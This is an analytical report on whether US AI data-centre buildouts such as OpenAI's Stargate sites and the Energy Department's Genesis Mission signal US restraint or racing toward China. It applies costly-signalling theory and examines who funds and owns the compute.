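# National compute buildouts and state AI missions as evidence against restraint by the United States and China

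## How could a data centre tell a rival anything about restraint?

The United States and China dominate the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and both are adding chips, data centres and power supplies for AI systems. Four programmes stand out: Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI; the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research; China's state investment funds; and its national computing network.

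In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The written statements after the talks left this out, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Earlier that day Trump had told a summit of Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" to manage carefully, and that his country would not allow anything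 to "control and stifle" it, according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*.

A sceptic of talk about restraint could argue that spending on AI shows what the United States and China really intend. Their most expensive visible AI efforts add capability, and there is no public record of either government giving up a project at the technology's leading edge. Whether spending reveals intent depends on what one state can learn about another's intentions from its actions, which scholars of international relations study as signalling.

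### Restraint in building and restraint in use

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. They also measure data centres by electrical power in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, and the figure may cover the whole facility or only its computing equipment. A buildout is a programme that adds compute on a national scale, whoever pays for it. A frontier project is an effort to train or operate AI systems at or beyond the current limit of capability, and it includes the compute its owner reserves for it.

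Restraint is a state's choice not to pursue an AI capability that it could have and would otherwise want. The most direct evidence of restraint would be a feasible frontier project that a government had reason to pursue but chose to give up. A country that lacks the chips to train a system is not showing restraint by going without it, and neither is a ministry that drops a project nobody wanted.

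Some writers use "restraint" to mean restraint in using AI rather than in building it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it had AI that made doing so easy. They worry that frightened adversaries might attack first, and they expressly set aside the option of not developing such systems. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions also concerns use, and neither leader committed to building fewer or weaker systems.

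*The Closing Window* (2026) deals with restraint in building and describes a possible international regime with thresholds on training compute, consolidation of AI hardware, limits on research, and verification between states. Its immediate recommendations do not include a halt, but they would give governments the means to impose one later, for instance by tracking hardware. One recommendation is that rivals tell each other where their major data centres are.

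A government can build the world's largest data centre and still sincerely intend never to attack anyone with the systems it runs, so the data centre is weak evidence about restraint in use. It is much more relevant to whether that government would leave a capability undeveloped. From here on, "restraint" means restraint in building.

### Cheap talk and four kinds of costly signal

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. A government that means to race can promise caution as easily as one that means to be cautious, so a rival who knows this will discount the promise, but need not ignore it. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, describes several ways that diplomatic exchanges can change what states believe about each other even when they involve no direct sacrifice. One is that a government that needs to be believed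 in the future has some reason not to bluff now. Patell and Guest likewise treat diplomatic assurances as noisy evidence with some value, and add that talks give states a setting to negotiate commitments that require them to give up more. So far, the September dialogue has perhaps offered no more than this.

A costly signal is an action that informs others because a state with different intentions would be less willing to take it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) gives the standard account, in which leaders can send such signals in two ways. They can sink costs, which means doing something expensive that the state pays for whatever happens next, such as building a military base in an ally's territory to show that it would defend the ally. Or they can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later only if they break their word. For example, voters may punish a president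 who vows on television to defend an ally and then doesn't. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two devices differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on the state's later conduct. These two properties make four combinations, two of which had no name. Installment costs, such as the yearly expense of guarding and maintaining the foreign base, fall in the future and do not depend on later conduct. Reducible costs fall now, but the state can recover some of them by doing what it said it would do. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters while threatening war. The shelters cost money immediately but would make a war less painful for the builder, so the threat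 becomes easier to believe.

Quek also tested the four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read about a country that threatens war over territory and sends a signal whose cost is 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then judged how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only when the cost was 10. Reducible costs also helped when it was 2. The participants were members of the public judging invented countries' threats to fight, so the results are little direct evidence of how an intelligence service would judge an offer to hold back, but they do suggest that a small gesture is often no better than none.

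Real actions rarely fit one category. Fearon's own example of a sunk cost was mobilising troops, but Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilisation also raises the chance of winning the war. Once his model included both effects, bluffing became possible again. A data centre is similar because it is expensive and also makes its owner more capable, so a rival cannot treat the spending only as a signal and ignore the capability it buys.

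Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner.

| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
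| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the state pays if it breaks its word | National policy statements; votes in international bodies; public commitments to test models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the state can offset the cost over time | More interpretable AI models; work on AI investment standards |

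Nearly everything in the right-hand column concerns how a country builds or monitors AI, and none of it is a decision not to build a system. The closest case in the brief is that of a company, Anthropic, which delayed releasing its Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. The brief classed the delay as an installment cost. However, Anthropic had already built the model and later released it.

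Two of the brief's cautions matter for data centres. Companies may weigh costs differently from the governments of the countries where they are based, which makes it harder to read a private investment as an act of state. States also send some signals unintentionally. Hardly anyone builds a data centre to inform a foreign ministry, but foreign ministries will still draw conclusions from it.

### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

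Fearon and Quek focused mostly on resolve, a state's willingness to fight for something. Signalling restraint requires reassurance, in which a state tries to show that its aims are limited. The state has a practical reason to try, because a distrustful rival takes precautions that hurt the state, such as American limits on China's access to advanced chips.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder than coercive bargaining. When a state buys weapons to show that it would fight, and it really would, the weapons improve its prospects, which offsets some or all of the expense. A bluffer that intends to back down spends the same money and gains little. Buying weapons therefore distinguishes a determined state from a bluffer, at a small net cost to the determined state.

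Reassuring a rival is usually risky. The military signals that Yoder collects from the literature include cutting one's forces, passing up easy expansion, accepting arms control, and avoiding offensive weapons even where they are more efficient. Each can leave a peaceable state more exposed to its rival or to third parties. Such states therefore hesitate, or send weak signals that a hostile state can copy without giving up much. Domestic politics also gives leaders less help with reassurance, since publics punish them more readily for concessions than for toughness.

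A government that builds a data centre to show it will compete in AI also gets a data centre it can use. To show that it will hold back, it must leave something unbuilt, and it gains nothing unless its rival believes it.

A hostile state that is growing stronger has good reason to behave well until it no longer needs to, so its good conduct now is weak evidence of how it will act later. Patell and Guest argue that, with AI, a state planning to exploit an overwhelming lead would gain even more from avoiding an early attack than a restrained state would, so it would pay any sunk cost the restrained state paid, and wait. But their argument is about restraint in using a lead, and it is much weaker when a state gives up the lead itself, because a government that truly abandons a frontier project has less to wait for. The rival must still be confident that no hidden facility carries on the work,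 and Patell and Guest think that ruling this out might require fairly invasive tracking of compute.

A rival may also be unsure which interest an action serves. Yoder's example is China's pressure for control of the South China Sea, which could reflect an interest in natural resources, military position, trade routes or national identity, only some of which threaten vital US interests. General-purpose compute is at least as ambiguous, because the same chips can be used for online shopping, chemistry research or weapons design, and a government with hostile aims would naturally point to the civilian uses.

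Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance, but scholars disagree about it. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes the dispute. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, expect competition even between states that mean no harm. Their opponents reply that a well-meaning state should always be able to find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be credible but is still safe enough to risk. For AI, the opponents' case depends on whether any frontier project is valuable enough that giving it up would impress a rival, yet dispensable enough that a government would dare to do so.

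### The restrained state, the racing state and the likelihood ratio

In a simple model, a rival is either a restrained state, which would hold back if the other side did, or a racing state, which would not. An observer cannot see which type it faces, and both types may say the same things, so it has to judge from actions. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an action favours one type over the other. It is the probability that a restrained state would take the action, divided by the probability that a racing state would.

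likelihood ratio = P(action | restrained state) ÷ P(action | racing state)

Here P(action | restrained state) is the probability that a restrained state would take the action. A ratio above one makes restraint more credible, and a ratio below one makes it less credible. At a ratio of one, the observer learns nothing, because both types of state were equally likely to take the action. Joining a dialogue on AI risks probably has a ratio close to one, since a racing state loses little by attending.

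Cost matters only through its effect on this ratio. Even a very expensive action carries no information about a state's type if both types would have paid for it. A racing state would build a data centre, but a restrained state, as defined, holds back only if its rival does. While the rival keeps building, the restrained state has its own reasons to build, including commerce, science and the fear of falling behind. The ratio for a buildout is therefore probably below one, but the sceptic's argument requires it to be far below one.

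Treating states as two fixed types is a simplification. Patell and Guest note that a state's intentions can change with the people in office or with the temptation of new power, so even a convincing signal describes a government at only one moment. But the simplification makes it easier to handle the sceptic's second piece of evidence, the absence of any known forgone project. That absence also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on how often a restrained state would leave nothing for outsiders to find when its competitor has not held back either.

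## Is Stargate an act of the US government?

A buildout can reveal a government's intentions only to the extent that the government is responsible for it. The US government's responsibility for Stargate is hard to judge because a president announced the project but private companies own it.

Donald Trump presented Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*, OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati investment firm MGX led the project. OpenAI would operate the data centres, Oracle would provide servers and leases, SoftBank would handle the capital, and Nvidia would supply many of the chips. The plan was to reach 10 GW of capacity by the end of 2028.

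In February 2026 the joint venture still had no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, relaying reporting by The Information, a technology news site. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build data centres of its own, but lenders would not back such large projects by a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. It went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made separate deals with each. "Stargate" is now mainly a name for the sites from those deals.

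### Whose money is it?

The largest deal is with Oracle, which agreed with OpenAI in July 2025 to invest more than $300 billion in 4.5 GW of new capacity, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. The two companies share part of the risk, so both pay if construction runs late or over budget. Oracle raises its money from investors. In early November 2026 it sold $10 billion of new shares and borrowed another $10 billion at interest rates between 7% and 8.5%, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Oracle says it now has all the funding it needs for its contract with OpenAI.

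At SoftBank's site in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI will sign a long lease and control the design, while SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy develops and owns the project. SB Energy also relies on private lenders. Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* says that in December 2026 the company was discussing loans of billions of dollars, at interest rates in the high teens, for a data centre that OpenAI will lease. Reuters took this from The Information and could not verify it. If the report is right, the lenders see a serious risk of losing their money, which they would be unlikely to see if the US Treasury guaranteed the loans.

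Published accounts of this financing mention no federal grant, loan or shareholding, but the federal government has helped in other ways. Trump endorsed the project, and in July 2025 he signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. His administration has also offered companies federal land. The clearest example is a campus in southern Ohio, which OpenAI does not call Stargate.

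The campus, PORTS-Pike, occupies the site of a former uranium enrichment plant and some surrounding private land. The energy, commerce and interior secretaries travelled there in March 2026 to announce it, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing the federal part to an affiliate of SB Energy, which plans to build 10 GW of data centres and as much new power generation. In August OpenAI took a 20-year lease on about 8 GW of computing equipment there, nearly ten times the amount at Abilene, the main Stargate site. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 0.8 GW in 2028 and construction to finish in 2032.

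Most of the money for the Ohio campus is private too. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and for faster environmental cleanup of the site. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing credit for the land, power supply and building shells of the first 4.25 GW (NVIDIA, 2026). If OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up a shortfall of up to $105 billion in its value, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources (cited in Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

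Government money enters mainly through the power plant, whose gas turbines are due to receive $33.3 billion of Japanese funding under a trade agreement that the Trump administration negotiated. This funding pays for electricity rather than chips. Local government may also contribute through a tax exemption. Pike County (2026) has proposed to exempt each data-centre building from property tax for 15 years. In return, the county, its schools and other local bodies would receive $1.5 billion if the company builds all 17 data centres. County officials published these terms for comment in November, and they are not yet final.

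The administration has tried to keep households from paying, through their bills, for the power infrastructure that data centres need. Under its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, companies promise to pay for it themselves. But the administration's offer of land extends well beyond OpenAI. In 2025 the Department of Energy listed 16 federal sites where it could invite companies to build data centres. The American Nuclear Society's news service has reported on plans for two more of the department's sites, at Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

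### What the companies have built

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its April 2026 survey of the American Stargate sites, *OpenAI Stargate*, found activity at seven sites and projected that they would exceed 9 GW by 2029, which is close to New York City's peak electricity demand. That would power about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much AI compute as existed in the world at the end of 2025. The survey's estimates for the individual sites add up to slightly less, between 18 and 19 million.

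The table below uses Epoch AI's April capacity figures. Three entries in Epoch's data-centre directory, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, update parts of it.

| Site | Planned capacity of the whole facility (GW) | Planned compute (million H100-equivalents) | Owner of the chips | Latest known progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 1.0 | Oracle | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026; the other two probably running since about November |
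| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | 4.2 | Oracle | Under construction; Oracle reported in November that it had all permits and that chips were arriving |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | 5.1 | Oracle | Under construction in September |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | 2.5 | SoftBank | Under construction; nothing running in July |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | 2.6 | Oracle | Foundation work in April |
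| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | 2.9 | Oracle | Foundation work in April |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Under 0.3 | SoftBank | Some cleared land in April |

Abilene is the only site known to be running, but estimates of its working capacity have changed. The first version of Epoch AI's survey put it at 0.6 GW. Oracle then posted that it had 200 MW of equipment in operation. Epoch took this to mean about 0.3 GW for the whole facility and corrected its figure within a week. In September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW.

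In its 1 November estimate, Epoch assumes that the last two buildings were also running by then. The campus would then have 824 MW of computing equipment, or just over a million H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Epoch estimated when the two buildings would start running by comparing satellite images of them with an earlier building, which took seven months from a similar stage. In late November ServerNews still described the campus as almost ready, so the estimate may be a few weeks early.

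The 824 MW covers only the computing equipment, while the 1.2 GW in the table also includes cooling and everything else on the site. A whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The ratio is higher at Abilene, probably because the summers are hot and the cooling system uses more electricity to save water.

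About an eighth of the planned capacity was running by the end of 2026, all at one site. That is already enough for a frontier project, since OpenAI has used it to train a leading model, which ServerNews calls Astra-6. The remaining capacity is less certain. Epoch warned of financing and equipment problems and of local opposition, which has already led Lordstown to ban future data centres. ServerNews also reports that gas supply problems will delay the New Mexico site.

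### How OpenAI dropped a site and the country lost nothing

In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped one part of the plan, an expansion of the Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre*. They had been discussing the expansion with Crusoe, the campus's developer, since mid-2025. The talks had dragged on over financing, and OpenAI kept changing its forecasts of how much capacity it would need. Winter weather had also put some of the buildings out of action for days, which strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe. None of the reported reasons involved safety or a government request.

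Oracle called the news coverage "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). But Oracle was defending the existing campus and its wider agreement with OpenAI. One of the journalists who broke the story confirmed that both were on track, though he still said the companies were not going ahead with the lease on the expansion. Other sources said OpenAI would get the missing 600 MW at other Stargate campuses.

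Nvidia wanted the new buildings at Abilene to use its chips rather than those of its competitor AMD, so it paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta as a tenant. Microsoft soon took the adjacent site instead, with a planned 900 MW, according to Epoch AI. The 600 MW and 900 MW figures may well describe the same expansion, with 600 MW for the computers and 900 MW for the whole facility, since the ratio between them is close to the one for the existing campus.

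Before March, the plans for American data centres included one expansion at Abilene, for OpenAI. Afterwards they included a Microsoft data centre at Abilene and more capacity for OpenAI elsewhere, so the planned national total rose. The real effect was probably smaller, because OpenAI might have used the other campuses anyway, and every new data centre competes for the same chips, turbines and electricians. As long as these are scarcer than tenants, another tenant can use them when one withdraws.

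Similarly, the developer Fermi lost the only prospective tenant for its site near Amarillo, Texas, in the autumn. The tenant, the cloud company TensorWave, had planned to lease up to 650 MW. Fermi soon announced an agreement for 600 MW with another, unnamed company, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. That company has not yet signed a lease, so the deal could still fail. TensorWave meanwhile agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW in several other data centres.

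Counting cancelled projects could therefore be badly misleading. OpenAI gave up a large data centre next to the one where it trained a leading model, but for commercial reasons, and another American company took the space. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is also based on the expectation that another tenant would replace OpenAI, since it covers SB Energy's losses only if OpenAI leaves and no one else takes the space.

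### A small part of American spending

Replacement tenants are easy to find because so many companies are building at once. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives a figure of $207 billion and adds that most of it went on chips and data centres. The rocket company SpaceX, which also runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned another $88.1 billion for the year.

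These totals include some investment unrelated to AI and some outside the United States, but Stargate is still small beside them. Its $500 billion over four years would average $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. Everything at Abilene is estimated to cost less than the $35 billion that Meta invested in a single quarter.

This spending depends on investors' patience. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in, but a year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published their results. Borrowing fills part of the gap. Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili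 record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital investment by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

If investors lost confidence, the American buildout could shrink by hundreds of billions of dollars without any decision by the US government. A rival would be wrong to interpret that as restraint, and for the same reason it should be careful about treating the current growth as evidence that the government is determined to race.

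### Should a rival hold Washington responsible?

The best evidence that Stargate is a private project is its timing. According to Epoch AI, builders began clearing land at Abilene, the main site, at the end of May 2024, almost eight months before Trump announced the venture at the White House. So at least the first two buildings at Abilene did not depend on his announcement.

The companies also have their own reasons to build. OpenAI says it is contracting for the Ohio campus because of its long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand for its products. It will pay the rent from revenue and money raised from investors. These interests overlap with the government's for now, but they can diverge, and at Abilene OpenAI's changing forecasts and the financing terms decided the matter. In costly-signaling terms, the money Oracle and SoftBank have spent is their own sunk cost. The American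 government has paid very little of it, so the total is weak evidence of how much the government would sacrifice to win.

The federal government is more deeply involved in Ohio. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the government was using assets such as federal land to "ensure the United States wins the AI race", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). In the same announcement, Bill Fehrman, the chairman of AEP, the utility that will help build the transmission lines, said that such an investment would not have been possible without the administration, SoftBank and his own company. Fehrman had an obvious reason to praise the administration, but the site is partly federal land, and the Japanese money came through a trade agreement. The department has also said that the campus could support national security research.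 In October, an assistant energy secretary was still promoting the project in Cincinnati, according to Steffen's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (2026).

Talking of winning a race is as easy as promising caution, and Wright was speaking to an American audience that likes to hear such talk. A rival that discounts the promises should discount the boasts too. The lease on federal land is better evidence because it is an action, but the government gives up little by signing it. It keeps the land, has a company pay for the cleanup, and can point to thousands of jobs in southern Ohio. A government that would gladly hold back if China did might still sign such a lease.

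A foreign government's beliefs about American companies matter as much as the legal position. Patell and Guest give several reasons why a rival might disregard the difference between a company and the state. The government can buy what the companies develop, and in 2025 the Defense Department made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government may also become more closely involved with the companies later. Even if it doesn't, a rival may wrongly believe that they are closely linked.

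A 2025 Columbia University dissertation by W. Xiao looked at how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The researchers "consistently drew connections" between the company's capabilities and the power of the American state, even though the link was weak, since DeepMind was based in London and its program played a board game. A 10 GW campus on Energy Department land, which three cabinet secretaries came to announce, would give them much stronger grounds for making that connection.

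The evidence concerns only one company and one episode from about a decade ago, and military researchers do not necessarily speak for China's leaders. It also shows only that the researchers counted a company's *capabilities* as American power, a reasonable precaution since a government in a crisis could buy or commandeer a data centre whoever had paid for it. The evidence does not show that the company's *decisions* reveal what the government intends. A Chinese analyst could sensibly add Abilene to an estimate of American strength and still learn little from it about whether Washington would accept limits.

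The government bears some responsibility even for the private sites, because it could do more to slow them down, such as refusing permits or keeping federal land for other uses. It has chosen to encourage construction instead. A rival can infer from this that the United States is not holding back at present. But whether a state is restrained or racing depends on what it would do if its rival offered to hold back too, and the government's choice is much weaker evidence about how it would respond to such an offer from China.

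Private ownership also makes restraint harder to carry out. The Department of Energy could cancel its own Genesis Mission, but to prevent a project like Stargate, the government would have to stop one company from building it and then keep others from taking over the site, power and chips.

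## What has Washington itself committed through the Genesis Mission?

President Trump created the Genesis Mission, the government's AI programme for science, by executive order on 24 November 2025. He assigned it to the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Officials choose the projects and fund them largely with public money, so the mission should be better evidence of the government's priorities than Stargate is.

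### What the order requires

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump declared that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He called for an effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project and cited his administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as an earlier step towards winning the race. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that officials went further, comparing the mission in scale with both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The Department of Energy says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

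The practical instructions are more modest and centre on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that gives researchers supercomputers, cloud computing, federal data, AI models for particular sciences, and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission, 90 to identify computers it could use, 120 to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 to review the government's robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, or by late August 2026, he was to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

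The department seems to have roughly followed this plan. It drew up 26 challenges, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, and unveiled the platform within the first year, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

However, the order provided no money. Only Congress can appropriate federal funds, so Trump made several of the main steps, including the August demonstration, "subject to available appropriations". Even the 90-day instruction on computers only called for finding machines that the government or its industry partners already had and suggesting improvements, not buying new ones.

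### How much of the money is new?

Officials and legislators have since attached several sums to the mission, and they are not all the same kind of money.

| Date | Sum | What it is for | Is it new federal money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | First awards, including work on the platform | Partly: from the 2025 tax law and other appropriations |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion (requested) | Three supercomputers and quantum computing | No: the administration wanted to reuse hydrogen funds, and Congress has so far refused |
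| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Commitments from more than 15 agencies | Not stated |
| July to October 2026 | $434 million | 297 research projects | Disputed |
| November 2026 | $467.8 million (draft ceiling) | Genesis work in three Energy Department offices | Possibly, if Congress passes it |
| By November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Compute and AI services from companies | No: private contributions |

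The first awards drew on money that Congress had already provided, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The Department of Energy then invited research teams to compete for grants. By October 2026 it had chosen 297 projects at a first-year cost of $434 million, or about $1.5 million each, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which relays another outlet's report. Most of the grants last only nine months. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories lead 87, and companies lead 19, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

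The largest sum is the more than $5 billion in "Federal commitments" that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced in July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities among the agencies' contributions. It does not break the total down by agency or year, or separate new spending from work the agencies had already planned. Congress had not yet passed a budget for the 2027 financial year, so the total cannot have included money from that budget. A rival would be unwise to count it as $5 billion of additional AI spending.

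The administration's request to Congress for 2027 is a clearer test of its willingness to pay. It asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, mainly to support the supercomputers. But Zhang (2026) found in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that this money would come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen energy under President Biden. Both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate's appropriations committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work. Congress still had not agreed on a figure on 23 November, a day before the mission's first anniversary.

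Companies have promised $2.5 billion more in computing, access to their models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for use. The companies bear that cost, not the government, and they may be valuing their services at the prices they charge customers, which would overstate it. The $1 billion figure for a research effort with Japan may also overstate Washington's commitment, because Potomac Officers Club's account of the project does not give the American share.

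### Did the mission take money from other science?

If little of the money is new, some of it may have come from other research. Soon after Trump signed the order, the journalist Adrian Cho reported scientists' fears that reorganising the department would shrink its Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. The administration's budget request strengthened those fears by proposing to cut the office by 13%. It also proposed a 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, another major funder of basic research. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the Genesis grants but worried about announcing them alongside such a cut, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

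Some critics say the department has already moved money. For example, Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* claims that the grants draw on the existing Office of Science budget rather than on new appropriations. This is a company blog post, so it is weak evidence alone. In November 2026, Darío Gil, the mission's director and the department's under secretary for science, "pushed back" on the claim that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

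The office's total budget supports Gil up to a point. It was $8.2 billion when Cho wrote and reached $8.4 billion in 2026, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOE Opens $400M Office of Science Funding Call for FY 2027* (2026) reports that in October the office also offered up to $400 million for research outside its more specialised funding calls. But money could still have shifted within the budget as the total grew. If all $434 million of the project grants had come from the office's 2026 budget, about $8.0 billion would have been left for everything else, less than the earlier $8.2 billion. The real effect was probably smaller, because some of the grants run for three years and other offices pay for some of them.

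The two sides may also disagree partly about labels. One of the October grants went to a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that uses supercomputers to calculate how fundamental particles behave. Physicists were doing these calculations long before Genesis, and the department might well have funded the project under another name.

Taking grants away from nuclear physicists to pay for AI would give a rival stronger evidence of determination than renaming those grants. But even by the critics' account, the project grants come to only about 5% of one office's annual budget.

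### The supercomputers

The mission's planned computers are also much less powerful than the companies' largest data centres. The department plans three new AI supercomputers: Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The laboratories expected to deploy Lux and Equinox in 2026. Each has about 10,000 AI chips, so together they would provide perhaps 50,000 H100-equivalents, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates for the Abilene data centre. Nvidia has announced that Solstice will have 100,000 chips, which would give it about a quarter of Abilene's computing power.

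A machine of that size could probably train a large general-purpose model if the department wanted one. But part of the $1.2 billion that Congress rejected was meant for running these computers and upgrading the buildings that house them, so their future funding is less certain. Gil told an audience in April that the government had a gap in its AI supercomputing capacity, and Liu reports that he has been particularly vocal about it.

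For now, the department relies on companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among its partners, and reports that the speed Gil hopes for depends on access to Silicon Valley's large AI supercomputers. This makes the government mostly a user of frontier AI. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow the training of new models, Genesis researchers could keep using existing ones.

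### What the projects do with AI

Gil has complained that people pay too much attention to the AI. "It's AI for something", he said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, meaning science and engineering. The grants mostly fit that description. The largest announced in July is a three-year, $60 million project to use AI to deliver nuclear power facilities faster and run them more cheaply. Another team is building a detailed computer simulation, or digital twin, of an experimental fusion device. Others want to design enzymes, tune particle accelerators and find geothermal energy.

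Researchers at Oak Ridge connected Google's AlphaEvolve to Frontier, a supercomputer already in operation. AlphaEvolve writes variations of existing code, and the researchers test whether they run faster or use less energy. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the laboratory, says work that could have taken months or years took days. His team still had to choose the goals carefully, and experts must check the code before anyone uses it for science.

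In November, as part of the mission, the department also released Genesis Agent Skills, a free public software package of technical guidance for researchers who use AI coding tools, according to *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*.

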